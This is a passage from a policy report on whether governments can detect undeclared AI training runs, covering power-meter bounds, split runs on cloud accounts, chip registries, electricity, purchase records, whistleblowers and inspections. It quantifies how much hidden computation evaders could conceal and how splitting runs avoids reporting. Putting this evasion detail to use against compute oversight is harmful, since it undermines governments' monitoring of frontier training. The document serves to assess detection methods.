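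In measurements on Nvidia A100 chips, a declared operation used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), a hidden one could use as little as 0.51, and γ was 2. Uncertainty about overhead adds 0.26 to the energy limit. If declared work occupies half the machine, the energy limit is 0.5 × (2.19 − 1.10)/0.51 + 0.26 = 1.33, and the time limit is 0.5 × 2 = 1. β is therefore 1, so metering could not rule out hidden work equal to the machine's whole nominal capacity.

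In the worst case over all values of h, β is 1.16. It can exceed 1 because the chip performs some simpler types of operation twice as fast as the declared type. The worst case falls to 0.66 if hidden work has to use the same type of arithmetic as the declared work, which is much more likely for training a leading model, according to the paper.

The bound is deliberately pessimistic because it assumes every unknown favours the evader at once, which a real chip may not allow. To see how much of the bound an evader could use, Kimpson and colleagues compared honest runs with runs that used the same energy but included hidden work. They hid 0.41 of the machine's capacity. The hidden operations were filler that did not train a model, so 0.41 measures how far the meter can be wrong about the number of operations, not how much useful training an evader could conceal.

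More knowledge brings the bound down. Each row of the table adds a condition to those above it.

| What the monitor knows or assumes | Worst-case β |
|---|---|
| Power draw and the type of arithmetic in the declared work | 1.16 |
| Energy cost of the declared work, from repeating it on the monitor's own chips | 0.34 |
| Hidden work costs at least as much per operation as measured parts of a real language model | 0.071 |
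| The chip was active throughout, so its overhead was not that of a cold chip | 0.059 |

Getting from 1.16 to 0.34 is harder than the table suggests. Repeating the work helps only if the monitor also knows the clock speed at which the operator's chip ran, and there is not yet a usable method for checking this. Without the clock speed, β stays at about 1. The 0.34 also assumes that the monitor's chips and the operator's use nearly the same energy for the same work. A100s differed by only 2–3% in tests, but different types of chip were not compared.

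Even a fraction of 0.059 amounts to a lot of computation at a large site. Ten thousand H100s could perform about 3 × 10^26 operations in a year at full capacity, and 5.9% of that is nearly 2 × 10^25, or nearly twice the European threshold. This is only an illustration, because the bound comes from measurements of individual A100s and the paper gives no version of it for a whole site.

The meter's two uses do not make up for each other's weaknesses. Suppose a data centre has permission to train only small models. The tracking method would detect a beat whether the operator was training a small model or a forbidden large one. To tell them apart, the monitor would have to count the operations in the run, which a power meter does badly.

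### Small and loosely connected nodes

None of the five studies tested a training run distributed across several sites. Some of their findings probably apply to such a run, but others depend on how large the nodes are.

Kimpson and colleagues restrict their claims to synchronous training, in which the chips keep in step. Low-communication training is usually synchronous within each site, though not between sites. A DiLoCo node with many chips still has to combine their gradients at every ordinary step, over its own fast cables. It should therefore have the same beat of about a second as a conventional cluster, and detecting that beat with a local meter would not require knowing about the other nodes.

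The size of the node matters more. The beat comes from chips pausing together to exchange data, which a chip working alone doesn't do. On a single A100 drawing about 370 watts, the paper reports that the beat changed the power by only a few watts, or 0.4%. A node of eight or 16 chips lies somewhere between that and a large cluster, and nobody has published a measurement of one with an external meter. In an office or a workshop, the meter would also record lifts, heating and other machinery, whereas the simulation assumed that all power use except the AI work was constant.

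Instruments closer to the chips can recognise training without the shared beat. The current probe did so on one chip. Rahman and Tajdari tested machines with up to eight chips and detected at least 99.6% of training under four disguises designed for several chips at once. Small nodes, such as the eight-chip machines that trained Covenant-72B, are therefore large enough to recognise, but the monitor would need either an instrument on each chip or readings it can trust. One probe per chip could mean about 800 probes for a year-long run just above the European threshold.

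A training method that dropped the common step even inside a node would be harder to detect. Kimpson and colleagues simulated one irregular run of this sort, and their three classifiers caught it in 47%, 59% and 100% of cases. Results that vary this much on a single simulated example are weak evidence of how real asynchronous training would look.

Distributed runs can also have a much slower rhythm. The chips that trained Covenant-72B stopped for about 70 seconds in every 21 minutes to exchange updates. The tracking method would miss this because it covers cycles of 0.6 to 3.3 seconds. But if power at two sites dropped at the same moments, many times a day, the monitor would have evidence that they were working together. No study has tested for such a pattern, and runs that use Google's newer method would not show it because they have no such pauses.

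Without such a link, a monitor could identify every node correctly and still not prove a violation, because the measurements at each site would look like those of a small, lawful training run.

All these instruments also have to be in place during the training. An evader would have to disguise the training at a metered data centre and still run some risk of discovery, but could train the same model undisguised at a site the monitor has never found.

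## Can cloud companies notice one run split among many accounts?

Cloud companies charge by the hour, so they know how many chips each customer has used and for how long. A rule could require them to report any customer who rents enough computing to train a large model. A developer could respond by splitting its training run among several accounts so that none reaches the reporting threshold.

Splitting a workload so that each part stays below a compute threshold is called compute structuring. The name comes from banking, where American banks have to report transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, so some customers split large sums across several days or accounts. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, warned that AI developers might do the same. They proposed that the US government make cloud companies check who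 their largest customers are, as banks must. Microsoft had already called for something similar.

The banking rule worked badly until regulators enforced it. According to Egan and Heim, regulators failed to enforce it from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. A $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985 then led banks to file many more reports, but it also led to more evasion by customers.

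### Splitting in time and splitting in parallel

A developer can split a run in time by training for a while on one account, saving the parameters and continuing on another. This needs no new training method, and the accounts exchange only the saved model. A developer can also split a run in parallel, using several accounts at once as the nodes of a distributed run. The accounts then have to synchronise, so low-communication methods such as DiLoCo have made parallel splitting much easier.

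In *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, Seferis and Fist (2026) consider both kinds of splitting and attempts to disguise training as other work. They regard splitting in time as the simplest and cheapest option for an evader because it changes only the paperwork.

Their method relies on five assumptions. Fewer than ten cloud companies can host a frontier training run. These companies can record how much computing each job uses and how much data it exchanges. They know who their customers are, and they share records of large jobs with one another or with a regulator. Finally, the developer wants the model within about 18 months. Seferis and Fist would count the method as a success if evasion were still possible but took three years or more, because the model would be out of date by then.

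The assumption about records is the best supported. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), which Fist wrote with Heim, Egan and others, reviews what cloud companies already collect. They keep billing records, which are hard for customers to falsify, and they monitor power use and network traffic to keep their equipment running. Customers could alter the power and traffic readings, but probably only by slowing their own work. Names, addresses and payment details are easier to fake. The companies do not normally see a customer's code or data.

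### The procedure

Seferis and Fist set out two algorithms, one that sorts jobs and one that adds them up. Together they work like this:

1. The cloud company asks the customer what each job is for. If the customer says training, the company records it as training.
2. Otherwise it compares three quantities with set limits: the job's total operations, its operations per second, and the rate at which its machines exchange data. A job over all three limits counts as training. A job over one or two counts as "potentially training", and the company ignores a job that is under all three.
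3. It takes the customer's remaining jobs and adds up the operations of those that ran one after another.
4. It does the same for jobs that ran at the same time and exchanged more than a set amount of data.
5. It also adds up combinations of the two.
6. It marks the customer for inspection if any of these sums exceeds the legal threshold, or if the combined speed is high enough to train a frontier model within three or four years.

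For a legal threshold of 10^26 operations, Seferis and Fist suggest a limit of 10^24 for a single job, so that the company also notices jobs that are only a small part of a run. They give few other figures, but the rest can be calculated from their rules. The table uses the three-year version of the speed limit. It assumes that an H100 performs 10^15 operations per second, because the algorithm counts what the rented chips could do in theory.

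| Limit | Legal threshold of 10^26 | Legal threshold of 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| Total for one job | 32 H100s for a year | 3 H100s for a year |
| Total for one customer | 3,200 H100s for a year | 320 H100s for a year |
| Speed | about 1,000 H100s at once | about 100 H100s at once |

### Argued, but not tested

The conclusion that detection is "likely feasible" rests on reasoning alone. Seferis and Fist did not test the procedure on real or simulated cloud records, or estimate its detection rate or false-alarm rate. They note that public datasets of cloud jobs do not represent frontier training. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists the same task, recognising workloads that a customer has split across accounts or companies, as unsolved.

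Their best argument is that a disguise can add activity to a job but cannot remove the computing that training needs. A customer who makes training look like a weather simulation still has to pay for the chips. Rahman and Tajdari object that the defence "collapses" if customers can disguise training from the cloud company. The objection is too strong for the sorting step, which can flag a job on its size alone, but it is fair for the next step, because someone still has to find out which flagged customers are really training.

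There could be many false alarms. Under a threshold of 10^25, a company that answered users' questions on more than about 100 H100s would qualify for inspection without training anything. A company that ran many small, unrelated training jobs in a row would also qualify, because the procedure adds up consecutive jobs without checking whether one continues another. Seferis and Fist accept false alarms because they argue that few companies can afford frontier training. Their argument is more convincing for 3,200 chips than for 100, which would cost about $2.5 million at the price Rahman uses.

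However, the cloud company is in a good position to investigate these alarms. It can ask the customer for an explanation and suspend the account if it doesn't get one. It can also read the chips' sensors, which in tests distinguished training from other work with high accuracy. Rahman and Tajdari point out that a cloud customer controls only its own software, not the underlying system or hardware. Forged readings, a serious problem when the evader owns the machines, are therefore much less of a worry here.

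### How much data gives a parallel run away?

Low-communication training could evade step 4 of the procedure, which links simultaneous jobs only if they exchange enough data. Seferis and Fist discuss one such technique, DiLoCo, and give three reasons to think their method would still work. First, a frontier run would still exchange a lot of data even if traffic fell a thousandfold. Second, the exchanges would come at regular intervals. Third, the technique might not scale, since the published experiments were about a thousand times smaller than a frontier run.

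Two of these reasons have weakened. A developer can change the timing of the exchanges. Covenant-72B is also far larger than the 100 million to 1 billion parameters that Seferis and Fist cite, though it is still much smaller than a frontier run.

Whether the volume of data is enough depends on a limit they leave vague. They would multiply the size of a frontier model by its number of training steps, then reduce the result by a "few orders of magnitude". For a model with 100 billion parameters and 100,000 steps, the product is about 20,000 terabytes. Dividing it by 1,000 gives a limit of 20 terabytes, and dividing it by 10,000 gives 2. A node that took part in the whole of Covenant-72B's run would have uploaded about 12 terabytes, so only the 2-terabyte limit on uploads would catch it.

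A strict limit may cause fewer false alarms here than on the public internet, because step 4 applies only to customers who already use many AI chips, and only to data that passes between their jobs. But some of these customers have good reasons to move data between sites, including the companies that openly train one model in several data centres. Seferis and Fist assume that a training run normally exchanges nothing with the outside world, which is no longer safe to assume.

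Seferis and Fist acknowledge that their method would fail in one case, when the parts of a run exchange almost no data. As a possible example, they cite research in which developers trained separate parts of a model, called experts, independently and then combined them. Nobody had shown this to work at frontier scale. If it did work at that scale, and the parts were also small, they think monitors might need hardware that can certify what it has computed.

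Egan and Heim propose a simpler safeguard within a single cloud company, which is to count all the chip-hours a customer buys, regardless of what the jobs are or whether they communicate. The company would issue warnings at, for example, 50% and 80% of the threshold, and cut off a customer who reached it without completing the identity checks. This count would overstate the size of many runs, since by their estimate developers use two to four times as much computing in total as the final training run needs. But it would cover runs split over time or into parallel parts, provided the company knew which accounts belonged together.

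### A run spread over several companies

A split run is harder to notice when the accounts are at different companies. At typical efficiency, a run of 10^26 operations would occupy about 8,000 H100s for a year. If a developer rented 800 from each of ten companies, each company would see a customer below the speed limit of about 1,000 chips and at a quarter of the limit on total operations. If the companies combined their records, they would see a customer at eight times the speed limit.

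Only around a dozen companies own enough data-centre capacity for frontier models, according to Heim and Konstantin Pilz in Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*. But a developer who splits a run can use smaller companies, since each has to host only one piece, and many more firms can supply 800 chips than 8,000. Any record-sharing would therefore have to include these smaller firms, as well as businesses that rent chips and sublet them.

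Closing the gap would take three things, starting with a reliable way to identify customers. An evader could set up a separate shell company for each account, so checking the name on the contract would not be enough. Egan and Heim propose that cloud companies identify each customer's beneficial owners, the people who control a business or own at least 25% of it. They expect some customers to hide their owners, but think so few customers will need huge amounts of computing that officials could investigate suspicious ones individually.

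The companies would also need to compare records. American competition law may restrict what rivals can tell each other, though Egan and Heim note that the authorities have accepted sharing information about cyber threats. Egan and Heim suggest private set intersection, a cryptographic technique that lets two companies find the customers they have in common without revealing the rest of their lists. It works only if both lists identify a customer in the same way, which is another reason to record the owners.

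Finally, the companies need a common form of report. They have to convert chip-hours on different chips into operations, and record the dates so that a regulator can add up jobs that ran in succession. Seferis and Fist propose sending the reports to a central body under customer codes instead of names. They consider this technically easy but politically hard, because the United States, the European Union and China would all have to cooperate. Otherwise, a developer could place part of the run in a country that did not share its records.

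### What the rules require

Seferis and Fist say that record sharing is only partly in place. The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 place duties on the developers of large training runs. Neither law's threshold for a large run by itself requires a cloud company to add up what a customer has rented.

The US Commerce Department proposed identity checks on foreign cloud customers in early 2024. ITPro's *US proposes new ‘know-your-customer’ restrictions on cloud providers* reported that cloud companies would also have to determine whether foreigners were using American data centres to train AI. Allison and Triolo (2024), in *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud*, expected final rules by the end of that year. In 2025, Kryś and colleagues judged that work on customer checks and workload monitoring was still too slow to deal with compute structuring.

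Congress has since taken up the related problem of foreign access to American chips over the internet. The Commerce Department's export-control bureau does not treat renting out chips this way as an export, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The Remote Access Security Act would let the bureau regulate such access and require licences for it. The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026. It was still moving through Congress at the end of July, according to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026). IAPS's policy brief *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* argues that the Senate version defines cloud services too narrowly. Because the bill is aimed at foreign access, it would do little about an American developer who split a run among American companies.

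Cloud companies collect identity and payment details for purposes such as billing and preventing fraud. These records might be enough to link two accounts at one company, but they don't show what the same customer has rented from a competitor.

### Why Rahman reaches the opposite verdict

Seferis and Fist call detection likely feasible for a cloud company that owns the machines, has a contract with the customer and can measure every job. Rahman writes that the problem appears to favour evaders, but that remark is about an outsider who has to search millions of encrypted connections. The cloud company starts with a short list of large customers, so it can tolerate a much higher false-alarm rate. It can also resolve an alarm by asking questions or switching off the machines.

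Both verdicts can therefore be right, but the optimistic one depends on identity checks and shared records that governments have not yet established. If governments established them, hiding a run on rented chips would become riskier, and some evaders would buy chips instead.

Seferis and Fist do not deal with the possibility that developers will use their own hardware. They expect developers to rent because frontier training costs around $100 million and few companies can afford the infrastructure. But the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP is well below the frontier, and Rahman prices the hardware for a distributed run of that size at $31 million. Egan and Heim suggest that large technology companies might keep the same records of their in-house computing. This would help with companies whose data centres the government already knows about, but a developer with undeclared hardware would have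 no reason to keep such records or hand them over.

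## Can chips, electricity, money or insiders reveal undeclared sites?

A developer that trains on its own undeclared hardware has no cloud company overseeing it and no meter beside its chips. But it still has to buy and power the chips, pay for everything, and employ people to install and repair the equipment. Any of these can reveal a site to someone who never looks at its network traffic.

Rahman is much more confident in these methods than in traffic monitoring. The table gives his ratings of how well four measures would work if governments adopted them.

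| Measure | Against private evaders | Against states | Burden on everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low | Very low |
| Memory threshold | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Challenge inspections | Medium | Medium | Low |

These ratings are one author's judgement, and no experiment stands behind them. He does not rate electricity monitoring or financial investigation.

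### A register of chips

A chip registry would record who holds each AI chip and where, and owners would have to report every sale, move and disposal. If the monitor knew where nearly all the chips were, an evader could not gather enough of them without leaving a gap in the records, so the monitor would not need to recognise training itself. Few companies make advanced chips, so the monitor can start counting at the factory. Rahman adds that distributed training wastes computing, so an evader needs more chips than an ordinary developer and has more to hide.

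Such a registry is still only a proposal. Scher and Thiergart think a simple version could start at once, with inspectors who visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. In a more advanced version, each chip would prove its own location. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. No signal travels faster than light, so if the reply takes t seconds, the distance d between the chip and the server is at most

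d = c × t / 2

where c is the speed of light. A reply after 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,500 kilometres. The owner can delay the reply, which makes the chip seem farther away, but cannot make it arrive early. Several servers together narrow the area further.

The result is a region, not a street address. That may be enough to show that a chip sold to Malaysia is not in Shanghai, but the monitor would also need the address in the registry to find a node in a city. Scher and Thiergart consider the secret key the main weakness, because anyone who extracts it can make the chip appear to be somewhere else.

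Chip tracking already exists on a modest scale. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The software can report where chips are. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that it covers more than 100,000 chips, and that Nvidia also plans physical checks after delivery but has not said how it will punish customers who refuse. For comparison, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by May the US Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers alone, though none had yet shipped.

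The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a way of tracking the location, or checking the inventory, of advanced AI chips sent abroad. It had not become law by early December 2026, but Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for half a century.

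The requirement could prove weak. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the text that a House committee approved in March. That text gave the department up to a year to act and counted "periodic on-site audits" as one acceptable method. Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that owners can move chips out before an expected inspection. Eastland's sources said that the bills had changed little since then, though the final wording was not yet public.

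Chip companies have disputed whether tracking is possible. In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the Act, said Nvidia staff had told him privately, but not in writing, that the company could track its chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia's November announcement weakens the association's objection, at least for software tracking on cooperative customers' machines.

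The Act's gaps matter more for finding hidden training runs. Congress wrote it to keep chips out of China. The committee's text covers chips that are exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country, so it would miss chips that stay in the United States and, on a plain reading, chips already abroad that never change hands. It also wouldn't cover chips that Chinese companies make for their own market. Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), an opinion article against the bill, claims that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, but gives no source.

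### Chips already sold

Rahman notes that most chips now in use lack the features needed for secure location checks, and that manufacturers cannot add them later unless the chips already have suitable firmware. This gap will last as long as those chips remain useful. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites an estimate that controls built into chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. An evader could also add untracked hardware to a smaller, registered cluster, because a distributed run can mix old and new chips.

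A registry would have to be nearly complete to rule out undeclared training runs by counting chips alone. Suppose there are 10 million AI chips in the world and the registry accounts for 99% of them, leaving 100,000 missing. Rahman's simulated runs use 32 chips to reach 10^24 FLOP, 544 to reach 10^25 and about 75,000 to reach 10^26, so the missing chips would be enough for any one of these runs. If the registry covered 99.9%, the 10,000 missing chips would be too few for the largest run but enough for 18 runs of 10^25 FLOP. To rule out even one 10^25 FLOP run, the registry would have to account for all but about one chip in 18,000.

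These figures exaggerate the danger somewhat, because many of the missing chips would be broken, scrapped or owned by people with no interest in training, and an evader would have to collect hundreds or thousands of them unnoticed. But they show why a registry protects much better against huge runs than against those just above the European threshold. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) expects the first count under its draft treaty to locate "a very large percentage" of existing chips and leave evaders little room. In this example, that would be true for a run of 10^26 FLOP only if the count located at least about 99.3% of chips.

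Scher and Thiergart suggest fitting existing chips with a separate security processor in a tamper-proof case, which they think engineers could design and test within two years. Because somebody has to attach the device, it would only help with chips the monitor has already found.

Rahman also says that a "fixed set" mechanism, which would allow fast communication only within approved groups of chips, would block the exchanges DiLoCo depends on. This is doubtful, because DiLoCo is designed to avoid fast communication. The Covenant-72B nodes uploaded only about 13 megabits per second on average, so a limit that stopped them would have to be thousands of times lower than the speeds inside a data centre.

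### Counting memory as well as computing power

The registration limit of 16 H100s in MIRI's draft treaty also covered chips at different sites "networked to perform workloads together". The treaty therefore already prohibited splitting a large run among small clusters, but anyone who did so would be hard to find.

Rahman noticed that the limit did not cover memory. Fifty A100s compute about as fast as 16 H100s but have 4,000 gigabytes of fast memory instead of 1,280. A node with more memory can hold a larger model, which makes distributed training more efficient. He therefore proposes that owners register any cluster that exceeds 16 H100s in either computing power or memory, and MIRI has changed its draft accordingly. Ordinary research machines with four to eight chips would stay below both limits.

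His paper says the change would raise the cost of a 10^25 FLOP run by about 50%, which would turn his $31 million into roughly $46 million. MIRI's April post says the change "nearly doubles" the cost of secretly training frontier-scale models, but it does not say how large those models are or which hardware it compared. Both figures could be right, since leading models now need far more than 10^25 FLOP, but only the paper's is specific enough to check.

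Both sources also say that an evader would need about five times as many nodes. The cost could rise by much less, because each node would contain fewer chips. If the memory limit cut each node from 50 A100s to 16, five times as many nodes would contain 1.6 times as many chips.

Rahman's tables suggest that some evaders would pay nothing extra under the new memory limit. In his cheapest runs of 10^24 and 10^26 FLOP, each node has 16 H100s, whose 1,280 gigabytes of memory are exactly at the limit. The cheapest 10^25 run also uses 16 H100s per node if each node's connection runs at 300 megabits per second instead of 100, and its hardware costs only $19 million. This run trains a smaller and weaker model than the one at 100 megabits per second, equivalent to 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP of efficient training rather than 6.4 × 10^24. The memory limit would therefore do more to hinder an evader who wants the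 best possible model than to stop anyone from passing a threshold that counts operations.

### Electricity and heat

Electricity companies already meter every building, so Ansari considers power monitoring ready for coarse detection, but not for recognising AI. He found no published false-alarm rate for detecting training from power use. Kimpson and colleagues later reported one for a simulated site meter, but they assumed that the monitor already knows which site to check.

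A node of 16 H100s would draw about 20 kilowatts, because an eight-chip server uses up to about 10 kilowatts. That is as much as 16 average American households use, and the node would draw it day and night for months. An electricity company could easily notice this load in a family home, but it would be unremarkable in a commercial building, where a cold store or server room can draw as much around the clock. All 34 nodes of Rahman's 10^25 run would together need about 0.7 megawatts, but no single meter would record the total.

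Almost all of this electricity turns into heat. Each thermal pixel in a Landsat satellite image covers a square about 100 metres across. Spread over that area, 20 kilowatts comes to 2 watts per square metre, compared with up to about 1,000 from the midday sun. Aircraft and satellites with sharper sensors might pick out a warm air vent, but thousands of ordinary buildings have those too. Rahman assumes that nobody could detect nodes of this size by their power or heat, and the arithmetic supports this for commercial premises but not for houses.

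China's ban on cryptocurrency mining shows how much electricity use a determined government can miss. Beijing ordered miners to stop in mid-2021. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, which estimates miners' locations from their internet addresses, put China's share of the world's Bitcoin mining at about a third in June, zero in July and August, and 22% in September. This sudden rebound suggests that many miners had kept running and temporarily disguised their locations. At the efficiency of mining machines then in use, 22% corresponds to roughly two gigawatts, nearly 3,000 times the power of Rahman's 10^25 run.

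The comparison has limits. Some local officials may have known about the mines and tolerated them, which would be a failure of enforcement rather than detection. Mining also has many independent operators. If the authorities shut down half of them, the rest can carry on, so the survival of mining as a whole is weak evidence of any one operator's chances. A training run has one owner, and the discovery of a single site can be disastrous for that owner.

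### Purchase records

Hardware purchases leave traces even where electricity use does not. Rahman estimates that a distributed run the size of Llama 3.1-405B's would need $441 million of hardware, and writes that private companies in market economies could not easily conceal purchases on this scale. He suggests that authorities audit organisations they suspect of undisclosed buying.

His argument is less convincing for smaller runs. Many companies could spend $31 million on servers without attracting attention, and $1.6 million, his figure for 10^24 FLOP, is a routine purchase. Nobody combines existing sellers' invoices, customs declarations and bank records to find out who is assembling chips for training. An evader can also buy through several companies or on the second-hand market.

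Recent smuggling cases show that buyers can hide much larger sums, at least for a time. *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026) cites reports that at least eight Chinese networks have each made deals worth more than $100 million. That is over three times the hardware cost of Rahman's 10^25 run. In December 2025 the US Justice Department described a network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips in about eight months. At $25,000 each, that would be about 6,400 chips.

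Even complete records can name the wrong customer. Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation* reports a letter from John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China. He wrote that Huawei used a front company called Sophgo to obtain millions of AI chip dies (the pieces of silicon that do the computing) from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC in 2023 and 2024. TSMC knew what it had made and whom it had billed, but not who would end up with the chips.

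Investigators may act slowly even after they become suspicious. US officials spent months looking into whether Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore and a large Nvidia customer, had helped to smuggle chips. Lau and colleagues report that the case passed from the Commerce Department to the Justice Department in late 2025, and that Commerce restricted exports to the company only on 23 November 2026, after newspapers had publicised the case. A training run that began when the case was transferred could have finished by then.

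An evader in the United States or Europe can buy chips legally and break the rules only later, by what it does with them, so it doesn't have to get them past export controls as a smuggler does. But it has to house and operate the chips throughout the training run, while a smuggler's work ends at delivery. The known smuggling cases also don't show how many networks investigators missed.

### Insiders

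Rahman thinks whistleblowers are particularly useful against distributed training, which takes more people. A small team can run one secure data centre, but hundreds of sites need buyers, installers and repair staff, any of whom might report them. Whistleblower programmes also need no new technology, so they work just as well for chips already sold.

Proposals to reward insiders for reporting violations are modelled on the US Securities and Exchange Commission's programme, which pays informants 10–30% of the penalties collected. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* puts the programme's total payments since 2010 at more than $2 billion. The Stop Stealing our Chips Act would offer the same percentages for reports of illegal chip exports, and would require a formal investigation of each credible report within 60 days.

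That bill is also unfinished. A House committee approved a companion bill by 43 votes to 1 in April 2026, and the Senate passed the bill itself unanimously in May, according to FastDemocracy's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*. Neither Eastland nor Lau and colleagues name it among the chip bills that Congress was considering for the defence package. Some rewards are already available. National Law Review's *Reporting Technology Import/Export Violations* describes both a Justice Department pilot programme that accepts reports of export violations and the False Claims Act, which lets private citizens sue on the government's behalf over certain frauds.

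All these programmes concern exports or fraud, so none of them pays for a report that a company has trained an undeclared model on chips it bought legally. Rahman recommends a parallel programme that would. California's SB 53 sets a maximum fine of $1 million, so a reward of 10–30% of the fine would be at most $300,000, which might not persuade a well-paid engineer to risk their career.

Even a very large reward may not persuade someone to inform on a state, because the informant and their relatives might face prison. The same catalogue of verification methods therefore suggests offering asylum to whole families.

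### How the number of sites changes the odds

The risk from insiders grows with the number of sites an evader runs. Suppose each site has an independent 0.1% chance of being exposed by an insider in a year, a number invented for illustration. The chance that at least one site is exposed that year would then be 0.5% with five sites, 39% with 500 and 99% with 5,000.

The next table applies the same invented risk to the runs that Rahman simulated.

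| Simulated run | Nodes | Chance of exposure in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 2 | 0.2% |
| 10^25 FLOP | 34 | 3% |
| Size of GPT-4 | 101 | 10% |
| Size of Llama 3.1-405B | 625 | 46% |
| Size of GPT-5 | 2,880 | 94% |
| 10^26 FLOP | 4,706 | 99% |

If human sources behaved like this, they would be unlikely to reveal runs near the European threshold but likely to reveal those near the Californian one. The memory limit would help a little near the European threshold, where using five times as many nodes would raise the risk for the 34-node run from 3% to 16%.

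MIRI is far more confident. Its post says that a hidden network "would require tens of thousands of nodes", that technicians would have to visit each one, and that an evader would be highly unlikely to keep the operation secret. With 20,000 nodes and the risk assumed here, exposure would be practically certain. But no run in Rahman's paper has more than 4,706 nodes, and a run at the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP needs only two. A few trusted people could set up two nodes, or even 34. MIRI's confidence is therefore reasonable for the very largest runs, but not for the smaller ones that would already break the treaty or require notice under European law.

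The calculation also depends heavily on the assumption that each site's risk of exposure is independent of the others. Suppose half of all evaders have staff so loyal, or so tightly controlled, that no site is ever exposed, while the other half face a yearly risk of 0.2% per site. The average risk is still 0.1%, but the chance of exposing a run with 5,000 sites falls from 99% to 50%. A state that controls its police and press may well belong to the first group, which is a good reason to rate whistleblowers low against states, as Rahman does.

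Small runs may be more likely to leak than the table suggests, because some people know about the whole project regardless of where the chips are. If the head office had a 5% chance of a leak each year, the risk for a two-node run would rise from 0.2% to about 5%. For such runs, programmes that reach researchers and managers would matter more than programmes aimed at technicians.

### Inspectors and undeclared nuclear sites

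An informant's report, an unusual electricity bill or a gap in a registry is only a reason to look. An inspection can then provide proof, if inspectors have the right to enter. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows "challenge inspections" of any facility in any member country, at short notice and with no right of refusal, but no country has ever requested one. MIRI's draft treaty would allow similar inspections of AI sites. Within one country, police can already search premises with a warrant if the suspected conduct is an offence.

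Rahman's precedent, the 18 inspections a year between the United States and Russia, is not evidence that a state would open an undeclared building. Under the New START treaty, each side could carry out at most 18 inspections a year, and only at bases the other side had declared. The visits stopped in March 2020. They do show that rivals will let each other verify a list, which is useful for a chip registry. The draft treaty's own precedent is the IAEA's demand for a special inspection in North Korea. In 1993 the North Korean government refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

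Intelligence services have nevertheless found several secret nuclear sites, though often late. In 2002 an Iranian exile group revealed the enrichment plant at Natanz, which was still under construction. Syria began building a reactor in the desert in about 2001, and foreign intelligence services did not establish that it was a reactor until 2007. In 2010 North Korea showed a visiting American scientist, Siegfried Hecker, a hall with what his hosts said were 2,000 centrifuges. The hall was in the Yongbyon nuclear complex, which satellites had photographed for years, but no government had publicly identified the hall.

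Hidden AI training would probably be harder to find than a secret nuclear programme. Enriching uranium takes specialised equipment and leaves radioactive particles that inspectors can detect years later, whereas AI chips are ordinary commercial goods, and an evader can unplug them and erase the disks. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* also predicts that covert AI research would be harder to detect than past weapons projects. It describes a cluster of eight H100s as effectively undetectable, and a node in Rahman's simulation has only 16. However, a very large distributed run would have thousands of sites, compared with a nuclear programme's few, and a mistake at any of them could reveal it.

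An evader could also finish training before inspectors find the site. Rahman limits his simulated runs to about two years, and the Syrian reactor stayed unidentified for roughly three times as long. If inspectors took that long to find a training site, they could still prove a violation if the hardware and records were in place, but the developer would long since have copied the finished model elsewhere.

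## Which experiments would settle whether detection is feasible?

Rahman asked for more research into whether any detection method is feasible, but no single experiment could answer a question that broad. The answer depends on where the monitor searches, how the evader responds, and how many mistakes the monitor can tolerate. Researchers can test these separately, provided they decide beforehand what counts as success.

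*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* gives an example of such a standard. It deals with checks meant to ensure that data centres only run finished models and do not train new ones. Its author would trust the checks if they met at least one of three conditions:

- They account for more than 95% of the computation.
- They wipe the chips' memory every few minutes.
- They repeat enough of the work to leave less than 0.01% of the output's capacity for smuggling data out.

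The author knew of no prototype that met any of them.

Experiments can measure error rates, but governments have to decide which rates to accept. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* describes a dispute over this in early 1963, when the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to check a nuclear test ban and the United States wanted seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, and every inspection was also a chance to spy. Neither number came from a technical expert. The treaty signed that year left out underground tests.

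### A traffic benchmark

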